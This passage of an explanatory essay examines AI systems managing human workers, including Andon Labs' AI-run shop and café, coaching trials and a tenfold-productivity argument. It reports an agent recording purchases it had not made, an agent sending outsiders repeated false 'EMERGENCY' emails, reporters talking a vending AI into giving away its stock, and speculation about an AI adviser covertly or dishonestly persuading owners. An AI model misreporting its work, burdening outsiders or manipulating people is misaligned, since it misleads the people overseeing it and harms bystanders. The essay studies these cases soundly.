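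An adviser could rotate tasks and time breaks for each person, perhaps if camera footage showed that someone had begun to favor one shoulder. Whether it did would depend on its goals. When Amazon's leaders shifted Soteria's focus to productivity, the analysts looked for the fastest pace that would leave the injury rate unchanged. They calculated that pickers in robot warehouses could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 if Amazon also raised staffing by 26 percent and gave people more than seven times as much unpaid time off. The plan also called for many more written warnings, which they had linked to injuries. An adviser with a similar goal might use what it learned about workers' bodies to get more work out of them. It would have a stronger reason to protect people it couldn't replace, such as the chip plant's technicians.

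## What has happened when general-purpose AI has managed people?

An Amazon scanner detects when a picker slows down, but a person has to find out whether the cause is a sore shoulder or a jammed conveyor. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, could ask the picker. It could also decide that the order can wait and give someone else the job. A few companies and researchers have tried putting such models in charge of people. Most of these trials are small and informal, but they involve AI that plans and converses, which makes it more like the adviser than any dispatch system is.

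### From matching jobs to planning them

Dispatch software starts with a list of drivers, a list of riders and a formula for a good match, so the jobs already exist. A manager whose goal is to update a client's quarterly report first has to work out what the jobs are. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, define this larger problem mathematically. They describe the state of a project at any moment as

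s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩,

where G is a map of the tasks and how they depend on one another, W is the workers with their skills and availability, C is the messages so far, X is everything the team has produced, and U is how much the client cares about cost, speed and quality. A dispatch system mainly chooses who gets which job. A manager in this model can also add a task, split one in two, change the order, inspect finished work or send someone a message. The manager can't see everything (the client's priorities may be unclear, for example), so some of its actions serve only to gather information.

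The manager needs a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. The best policy maximizes the expected total

E[Σₜ rₜ],

where rₜ is the manager's reward at time t. Finishing the project adds to the total, and breaking a rule subtracts from it. Workers have rewards of their own, so an analyst may keep polishing one chapter when the project needs them to help a colleague. If workers also learn how the manager behaves and adapt to it, as drivers do with surge pricing, the manager's best policy depends on theirs and vice versa.

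A language model approaches this problem by writing a plausible plan based on its training, then revising the plan as people reply. It can therefore take on work that nobody has reduced to a formula, but unlike the Hungarian method for matching drivers, it doesn't guarantee a plan close to the best one. It can also work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so it depends on stored notes for earlier information and may fail to look them up.

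Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 20 simulated projects. The managers could reach the goal, obey the constraints or finish quickly, but they couldn't reliably do all three at once. This is evidence about how AI directs work, but no real employee had to follow the directions, and current models are much stronger than GPT-5.

### A shop in San Francisco

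Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The shop opened in April 2026 as Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company had given Luna $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and asked it to set up a profitable store. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone.

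In *On Running a Real Business*, written thirteen days after the opening, Luna said it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. For example, it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the work schedule without anyone's approval. When a checkout tool broke, it asked the humans at Andon Labs, whom it called "the Board". It relied on two employees, Felix and Kaia, for all physical work.

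A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and others saw the arrangement differently. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. It also quotes the clerk, Felix Carson, who told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist.

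Carson sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room, because going there would leave the sales floor unattended. Alibaba's packers deviate from instructions in a similarly useful way when a teapot doesn't fit its box. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to pick it up. Even so, Carson calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

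The shop has not made a profit. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, which would explain most of a $40,000 loss over five months if the rent came out of the same account. Luna also made some poor purchases. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, spent $700 on prints of its own art, and often reordered products that weren't selling.

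These losses are weak evidence of how well Luna directs people. When Carson spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. Better instructions to the clerk can't raise sales much when so few people come in. There is also no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with.

### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker. TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives a detailed account based on reporting by The Decoder. Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker. The handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if there were more after that. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

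The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally recorded only six of the 17. On one of the late shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card and bought them even after Luna withdrew its approval. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

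Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the rules but proposed only a verbal warning. A researcher then pointed out that there had already been several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record only after that, and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company had been the worker's legal employer all along, and the worker had guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

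Accounts conflict on how strict Luna had been before this. Stan reports that Luna had spent months issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training. But TechFeed also cites an earlier Andon Labs report that Luna and a second AI manager in Stockholm had responded to 27 late arrivals without issuing a single warning.

Software had already ended people's work, and with less supervision, before the firing that The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) calls an apparent milestone in AI's evolution from tool to boss. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had permanently removed drivers for low ratings without any human involvement. In Luna's case, people prompted the decision, supplied missing facts, reviewed the result and acted on it. The new part is that Luna wrote the rule about lateness itself instead of following a programmed one and, once reminded, made a case from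 the worker's record.

A much simpler program would have applied the rule better. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts averages three late arrivals in about four shifts, so a spreadsheet of scheduled and actual opening times would have shown the pattern in the first weeks. An employer could have ordinary software keep the records and prompt the language model when someone crosses a threshold. Forgetting the handbook therefore looks like a flaw in one setup, and the adviser probably wouldn't have the same flaw.

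### Too kind, then too strict?

Luna's usual failing was leniency. Luna and the Stockholm manager approved all 26 time-off requests they received, including some that meant closing the shop. Luna also approved a seven-day work week for one employee, which may have broken California labor law. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a post on LobsterBlog, which is apparently written by an AI, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Overwork can come from a manager that agrees to every request as well as from one that pushes people, as Amazon's system does.

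Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the late worker "much sooner". He worries more about future models, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals ruthlessly.

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven other models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal all three times, and the more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate check, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, recommended dismissal in only 20 percent of runs. Small differences among the seven models mean little, because each had only three runs. A model that recommends dismissal 80 percent of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

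The same models were far less strict about hiring. Luna's preferred replacement had changed jobs often and missed the first interview, but the models recommended hiring the candidate in all 21 replays. They treated the frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's conduct, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna then failed to reach any of the references, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the candidate didn't get the job.

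The models handled an explicit condition well once a person pointed it out, but they rarely looked for one themselves. Luna had the same problem with its handbook. A manager with this weakness depends on people to notice problems, which is the part of the job Andon Labs was trying to delegate.

All of this evidence concerns how models evaluate workers and candidates. It doesn't show whether workers produce more when a model decides what they should do next. The debt-collection experiment, in which AI feedback raised the amount collected, is also mainly about evaluation, because employees received comments on their past calls but no direction on new ones.

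Luna has run on several models. Stan names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and both may be right for different months. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the shop's tablet listed Claude Fable 5.2. The dismissal and the replays date from August or earlier, so they may understate what an AI manager can do now. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for other organizations that want to try Pion, the platform on which it runs its businesses.

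### The eggs in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second AI manager, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. In its first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this account from Andon Labs. Mona also responded to fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches.

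The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". It eventually held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine liters of coconut milk.

Anyone standing in the kitchen would have known there was no stove. This is soft information in its simplest form, and unlike what managers in Peru knew about their analysts, it would have been easy to get. Mona could have asked a barista for a list of the equipment before ordering. Language models can ask such questions, which gives them an advantage over the algorithm in Peru, but Mona had to know there was something to ask about. The oven suggestion is a more worrying error, because Mona made it after learning there was no stove.

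Mona's mistakes also took up the time of people outside the café. Mona applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, so the police sent the application back. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders. A company that measured only its own staff's output would not count the time these people lost.

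Mona did some things well. Andon Labs' café uses a lead agent to oversee other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer communication (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). To hire a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offer. Petersson has also said that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities.

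In at least two real workplaces, an AI has hired people for physical work. A third case involved online work. *Welcome Aboard* (2026), an episode of the podcast Shell Game, follows Julia, a human who took a contract to run social media for HurumoAI, a company with a staff of AI agents. The job went worse than the bumpy start the host had expected.

### Many requests at once

Managing two clerks is much easier than managing a workforce. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo take orders from roughly 25 journalists at Fortune for things that attendees would need. Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson acknowledged that the agent is very good at a single task but gets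 "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

One remedy is to run a separate copy of the model for each worker, but the copies then have to share information. Otherwise, one copy might send a worker to fetch the last ladder after another has assigned it to someone else. Each instruction would be sensible on its own, but one worker would come back with nothing. An adviser for a whole country would face this problem millions of times, although ordinary databases already prevent many such conflicts.

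People can also try to game a conversational AI manager by persuading it, whereas drivers have to trick a surge map by changing the numbers it receives. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its whole inventory. Vendo was harder to fool. One Fortune editor used another AI to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the request, along with orders for firearms and marijuana.

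### Experiments with AI managers

The anecdotes from Andon Labs include no comparison, so they can't show whether an AI manager makes a team more productive. Zohrehvand and colleagues ran an experiment with a comparison, and they pre-registered it, committing to their plan before collecting the data. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), the performance of human teams improved when an AI manager coordinated them through communication alone.

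This evidence comes closest to the adviser's case, because the AI could affect the result only by what it told people. It suggests that an AI can be useful without doing part of the work itself, such as drafting replies for customer-support agents. But Agachan and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence and don't give its size, and a gain of 3 percent would mean something very different from one of 40 percent. It also matters whether the other teams had a human manager or none, because even a mediocre coordinator may be better than nobody.

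Agachan and colleagues' own experiment tested the effect of a manager's authority, but with AI workers. Teams of language models wrote reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. A panel of five AI judges rated the reports as somewhat clearer and more useful when the manager could only comment. The difference came from the revisions, since first drafts were equally good in both kinds of team. The final reports under a manager with authority contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

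Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give feedback. Their data support the second claim better than the first. A program could check only the technical specifications in the reports, and both kinds of team got nearly all of those right, so authority had almost nothing to improve. Language models also tend to give in to criticism from an authority, while people may react differently, as Carson does by staying at the counter.

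### When following the AI becomes the default

Carson can ignore Luna without much risk, partly because Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay, but other workers have to justify themselves. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. In healthcare, the AI gave advice and clinicians made the decision. In finance, the AI approved or denied loans, and bank employees had to explain to customers decisions that the employees hadn't made and often didn't understand.

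The five people in the management group worked with systems whose output had become the default. Two were crew members at a chain, and the others were a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. Their systems made schedules or recommended decisions and weren't chat models like Luna. The recruiting director said the team usually went along with the AI and added, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

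The recruiting director was allowed to choose another candidate but felt pressure to comply, because accepting the recommendation took no effort while rejecting it meant having to argue. Such a default could get good recommendations followed, but it could also keep bad ones from being noticed, since people are likely to object only when they are confident and have time.

Workers also stopped following the system when nobody was checking. One crew member said that staff would follow it for a while after someone came in to check, then go back to working as they liked. The supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else." Both could be right, because workers see how an assignment affects their own shift, while the analyst sees the other tasks that depend on it.

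The crew member also wanted to know why one colleague was always at the bar. Explaining a single shift wouldn't have helped much, since the complaint was about a pattern over many weeks. A language model with access to the schedules could answer such a question in seconds, and could change the rotation if the complaint was fair. But it can also give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system made the assignments, and a worker would struggle to tell that explanation from an accurate one.

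The same worker missed talking to managers and colleagues, which there was much less reason to do once the system assigned the work. Staff had also used those conversations to ask questions, arrange exceptions and learn the job. A conversational AI could replace some of them. Lee and colleagues cite research on AI agents that stand in for managers, in which workers accepted the agents as a supplement to their manager's communication but rejected them as a substitute. Five interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they suggest that an AI manager that speaks to each worker separately may have to leave time for workers to talk to one another, so that newcomers can learn things the system doesn't teach.

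## Would the gains be far larger under a superhuman adviser?

Most of the larger studies of algorithmic direction found gains below 20 percent, but some researchers expect a superhuman AI to raise physical output about tenfold, mainly by telling people what to do.

### The case for a tenfold gain

Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman imagines a time when AI does intellectual work better than any person but robots are still scarce. The world was then making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. Hands would therefore be in short supply, and billions of people already have them. The argument has four premises:

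1. Physical motion is a small part of most work. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their paid time looking at things or deciding what to change. Shulman supposes that motion makes up about 10 percent of all work.
2. An AI could coach an untrained person. The worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, so that the AI could see, hear and speak, and would get better guidance than any human coach could give.
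3. Matching the world's most productive workers would raise typical output five or ten times. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000.
4. Office workers could move to manual tasks once AI did their old jobs. In a rich country, this could multiply the hands available for physical work by about ten.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them together would count some of the gain twice. If 10 percent of a country's working hours consist of motion, devoting every hour to motion increases it tenfold. The extra hours could come from a mechanic who no longer has to stop and think, or from an accountant who becomes a mechanic, but the total increase is still tenfold. The best workers are also productive partly because they waste little time deciding what to do, so the third premise includes some of the same gain.

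Davidson and Hadshar divide the gain differently, allowing a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for people who switch from cognitive to manual work. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. In a forum version of the note, they say a gain of this size could happen within a few years.

Their factor for workers comes from two studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 740, produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Their factor for firms comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean was 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. They used two standard deviations rather than three because AI would be slower to improve a firm's equipment than its planning. The two factors may overlap, since the best firms probably employ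 many of the best workers.

Marshall Brain's 2003 story *Manna* is an earlier depiction of the idea. A fast-food chain installs software that breaks every job into small steps and talks employees through them over headsets. The software tells an employee cleaning the restroom to put out the warning cone, then gives the next step once the employee has done it and said "OK". Within about three months, the workers' performance nearly doubles, and the chain later cuts more than 3,000 managers. The software then spreads to construction sites and hospitals. One character notices that it doesn't matter whether the person wearing the headset is a hard worker or a slacker.

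### How much time direction can save

Suppose a job takes an hour, and physical motion takes a share m of that time. If direction removes everything else and leaves the motion unchanged, the job takes m hours. Output then rises by a factor of

1/m,

which is 10 when m = 0.1 but only about 1.4 when m = 0.7. The near-doubling in *Manna* would require motion to take little more than half of the working time, unless the software also saved some of the motion.

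Removing everything else would be difficult. If direction removes only a share r of the other time, the factor is

1 / (m + (1 − m)(1 − r)).

| Share of time spent in motion | Half of the rest removed | 90% of the rest removed | All of the rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 70% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

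Even in a job where motion takes up only 10 percent of the time, output doesn't double until direction removes more than half of the rest. Better thinking can't remove all of that time. Glue has to dry, and the worker has to listen to the instructions. An electrician has to look at a wire while stripping it, and the adviser can't do the looking for them.

Workers also rest while they think. If a worker can keep moving for only 60 percent of a shift, a job that involves moving for 10 percent of it can gain at most a factor of six.

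But the limit can also be too low, because good planning can reduce movement as well as thought. Grouping warehouse orders, for example, raises the pick rate by reducing walking. An adviser that found a way to build a wall with half the movements would double the limit for bricklayers.

Shulman offers the 10 percent figure as a supposition, and the argument is very sensitive to it. The figure is more plausible for a whole economy, which includes office workers, than for manual jobs. If motion takes up half of a roofer's day, eliminating the time spent on everything else can at most double the roofer's output.

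The formula also shows why modest gains in warehouses are not evidence for or against an AI multiplying output several times elsewhere, such as in a repair shop. Scanners had already removed most of the thinking from a picker's job before the experiments began, by showing where to go and what to take. If motion takes 70 percent of a picker's time, even a perfect adviser that eliminated the other 30 percent would raise output by only about 40 percent.

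A better test would be work in which people spend most of their time figuring out what to do. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) describes a small test of this kind, in which nine people did an industrial assembly task with and without a wearable assistant. With the assistant, their average time fell from 542 to 219 seconds, making them about 2.5 times as fast. Unless the assistant also reduced the movements needed, motion took up at most 40 percent of the original time.

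However, the right comparison for a factory is an experienced assembler, who already knows the steps. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) tested 29 scrub nurses, who prepare instruments for surgery. They assembled instruments faster with instructions in a headset than with a paper manual, but the benefit was among nurses who had used the instrument sets fewer than four times. Direction can make newcomers useful quickly, but the lasting gain is much smaller if practice would soon have done the same.

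### Can coaching replace practice?

A person can know exactly what to do and still lack the skill to do it. Heart ultrasound is a good test of whether an AI can supply that skill, because the operator must find the heart between the ribs and tilt a probe by small amounts until the picture is clear.

In a trial by Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience got half a day of training and practiced on up to nine patients each. They then examined 240 patients with software that showed the probe's position next to its target position. An expert examined the same patients without the software. All of the nurses' exams were good enough to judge the four features the trial focused on, such as the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The nurses did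 worse on some harder views. For example, 78 percent of their exams showed the large vein below the heart well enough to judge its size, compared with 98 percent of the experts' exams.

This strongly supports Shulman's second premise in one demanding task. But the trial had no group of novices working without the software, so it can't show how much of the success came from the training. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, a randomized trial, made that comparison and found that novices with AI guidance were faster and got better images than those with ordinary devices.

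Results outside large hospitals were weaker. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) followed ten nurses, doctors and health workers in rural Australia who used a different guidance program on 181 patients. The users got usable images from beside the breastbone in 72 percent of patients, from near the tip of the heart in 55 percent, and from both places in only 45 percent. The researchers concluded that AI guidance was better suited to times when no specialist was available than to routine use.

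In two small tests, AI guidance didn't help novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports that novices looking for a view of the abdomen took a median of 85 seconds with AI and 53 without, and their images were no better. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, tested 14 novices and 10 more experienced doctors on a view of the heart, and only the experienced group's images improved. Both tests measured the immediate effect of the guidance, so the novices may have needed more time to get used to it.

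Ultrasound also suits the AI because the screen immediately shows the result of every small movement. An adviser teaching someone to weld could see the outside of the joint but not whether the metal had fused inside.

The largest test of a long hands-on job was discouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of lab tasks. Half could use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of the chatbot group and 6.6 percent of the others. These were only four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The chatbot group seemed to get somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

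Those chatbots answered questions and looked at photos that participants uploaded, but they didn't watch people work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to move. An AI that sees through the worker's glasses might do much better. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that, according to a professor involved in the project, junior scientists with a week of training on such a system, LabOS, got results in one procedure that were virtually indistinguishable from experts'.

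Speed and success don't always improve together. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025), 12 people did four short tasks, from making tea to applying a tourniquet. With AI guidance through a headset, 70 percent of first attempts succeeded, compared with 29 percent with paper instructions and 20 percent with none. But the guided participants were slower. That would be worthwhile where a mistake ruins the product, but not where people already make few mistakes, as in picking.

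Together, these trials suggest that AI coaching can cut training for some skills from months to days, provided the AI can see the result of each movement. They are much weaker evidence that coaching can make a typical worker as good as the best. A superhuman adviser would be far more capable than any of the systems tested, and its better advice might close some of that gap. The rest would take practice, because muscles and balance improve through repetition.

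### Missing tools and missing information

Workers in rich countries earn more partly because they have better machines, roads and power supplies, and advice can't substitute for these. Shulman acknowledges this and calls the five-to-tenfold estimate a "naive view" that ignores the delay in building new tools.

A standard economic formula gives a rough idea of what that delay costs:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

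where Y is output, K is the stock of tools and buildings, L is the amount of effective labor and A covers everything else. If coaching and new recruits make L ten times as large while K stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. That may still be too optimistic for a particular workplace. If every digging crew already has as many people as its one excavator can keep busy, more people add almost nothing.

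Longer operating hours would get more out of existing tools. A workshop that is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could run about four times as long, and former office workers could staff the extra shifts. A chip plant that already runs day and night would gain nothing from this.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more pessimistic about the early years than Davidson and Hadshar. Binder modeled an economy in which AI can do all human cognitive work, using government data on what each American industry buys from the others. In the model, total production takes several years to double, mainly because the machine tools needed to build robots and new factories are scarce. Electricity generation alone takes about four years to double. The model assumes 2017 production methods, so it leaves out most of what an adviser could gain by improving them. But it shows that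 a tenfold increase within a few years would require an adviser to get much more out of existing equipment.

An adviser would also need soft information, such as that a machine's handle feels loose or that the only person with the key to the storeroom leaves at three. A phone's camera can't show these things, but an adviser that had watched thousands of similar workplaces would probably know what to ask, unlike Mona at the café in Stockholm.

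Workers might not want to answer. The only person who can keep an old machine running is hard to replace, and explaining how to do it would end that protection. In *Manna*, the software avoids relying on workers' answers by having customers press buttons when something is wrong and sending one employee to inspect another's work. These checks can reveal a dirty sink, but they wouldn't uncover a trick that a mechanic has kept private for 20 years.

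Moving office workers to manual jobs raises different problems. Some would be too old or unwell for heavy work, others would live far from the work, and crowding beginners onto building sites could cause many injuries. Workers whose office jobs had been taken over by AI would have a strong reason to switch, though Davidson and Hadshar point out that a large supply of new manual workers could hold wages down. Their factor of two for this change seems more realistic than Shulman's ten, at least for the first few years.

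### What the adviser gains and loses

Today's results could understate the gains from a superhuman adviser. Unlike a scanner, the adviser could explain why it is sending a picker to the far end of the building and change the plan when the picker objects. It could also direct work that today's software can't track, and it might find methods that no worker uses.

However, companies first introduced software where work was easiest to direct, such as in warehouses. A plumber who opens a wall may find pipes that aren't on any plan, so the adviser would often have to revise its instructions, and some of them would be wrong.

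Employers also back today's instructions with their power over pay and dismissal. Alibaba's packers followed the software for about 94 percent of packages, while the taxi drivers in Yokohama, who were free to ignore their app, used it on only 5 percent of searches. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different and each driver gained little from the app. But it suggests that people may follow instructions largely because of their employer's power over them, and only partly because the instructions are good.

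A company or government that owned the adviser could supply the wages and threats, and workers would probably comply about as much as they do now. An adviser acting on its own would have only its advice, unless it found money to pay people or made them want to help.

### Could persuasion replace an employer's power?

AI is already very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In text chats about political issues, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI.

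The last experiment measured an action. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21.

Giving up 21 pence is much easier than working a night shift. A wage also gives people a reason to return the next day, while the effect of a conversation fades. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

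An adviser could argue its case every day, but the only long-running test of repeated persuasion was covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the topic arose naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

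This is partly because 40 percent of users in the covert group never encountered the topic. An adviser that talked to workers all day would have far more opportunities. But the covert arguments also had little effect on the people who did encounter them, and people with more openings for such arguments were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. An adviser would probably do better by openly asking for help than by quietly trying to win people's loyalty.

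An AI adviser might also be less persuasive at work than in these chats. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage largely to the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had extra coaching. A worker whose hands are busy has to listen, and a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute. Speech at that rate is faster than the debaters' writing but much slower than reading a screen.

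Persuasion could be more useful if the adviser aimed it at the people in charge. If it convinced one factory owner, the owner's control over wages would back its instructions to thousands of employees. The owner might also struggle to detect dishonesty. In the experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. But an owner could compare the adviser's promises with the factory's results, which people in a 14-minute chat could not do.

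So far, persuasion looks like a useful addition to an employer's power but a poor replacement for it. However, the experiments tested current AI on strangers, and a superhuman adviser that had known someone for years might be much more persuasive. The experiments also leave out causes that people already care about. Volunteers work hard without pay after a flood, and an adviser that could convincingly present its plan as an emergency might get similar effort for a while.

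### When everyone gets the same wrong instruction

Human managers make many mistakes, but they usually make different ones. Suppose each of 1,000 workplaces has a manager with a 1 percent chance of giving a seriously wrong order on any day. About ten workplaces fail each day. Now suppose one adviser directs them all, with a 0.1 percent daily chance of a serious error that reaches every workplace. The average falls from ten failures a day to one, but all 1,000 workplaces fail on the same day, about once every three years.

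For an ordinary business, the lower average would be worth having. The concentration matters more where workplaces rely on one another as backups. If one water plant fails, its neighbors may be able to help, but not if they all followed the same bad instruction.

A single fault in a chatbot can spread widely. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those users could see that the answers were off topic. If an adviser gave workers the wrong setting for a machine, the error would be harder to notice, especially for workers who had never done the job without the adviser.

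Using several AI systems would help only if they made different mistakes. The seven models that Andon Labs tested all recommended hiring the same doubtful candidate. A better safeguard is to try each new method at a few sites first. An adviser that watched every site could also warn the other sites within seconds of the first failure. A warning would work well for a jammed conveyor, but a weak concrete mix might not crack until crews had poured it into 1,000 foundations.

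### How long would it need people?

Shulman expects the period of AI-directed human labor to be short because that labor would go into building robots. Judging by the weight of its current output, a converted car industry could produce about a billion human-sized robots a year. Shulman estimates that robots could outproduce human physical labor in less than a year.

Binder expects a slower start, with robot production growing from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. If 50 million robots each worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do the work of about 210 million people working 40-hour weeks. That workforce would have to double almost four times to match three billion people. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, so human manual labor could remain important for several years after robots entered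 mass production.

Some work would depend on people for longer. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This is the same logic as the 1/m limit, with m = 0.05. An adviser would be most valuable for those remaining tasks, if people could learn them quickly.

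The adviser's work could shorten the period. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes how glasses can guide a person through a task and also record demonstrations that train robots. A mechanic who followed the adviser's instructions would then be helping to train a replacement, and so would have another reason to keep some techniques private.

Even a short period could affect who gains a decisive strategic advantage. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If directing people well let one country build its first large robot factories two years before its rivals, the resulting lead could be much larger than its gains from the human labor itself. But a country with a weaker adviser and more machine tools might still build them first.
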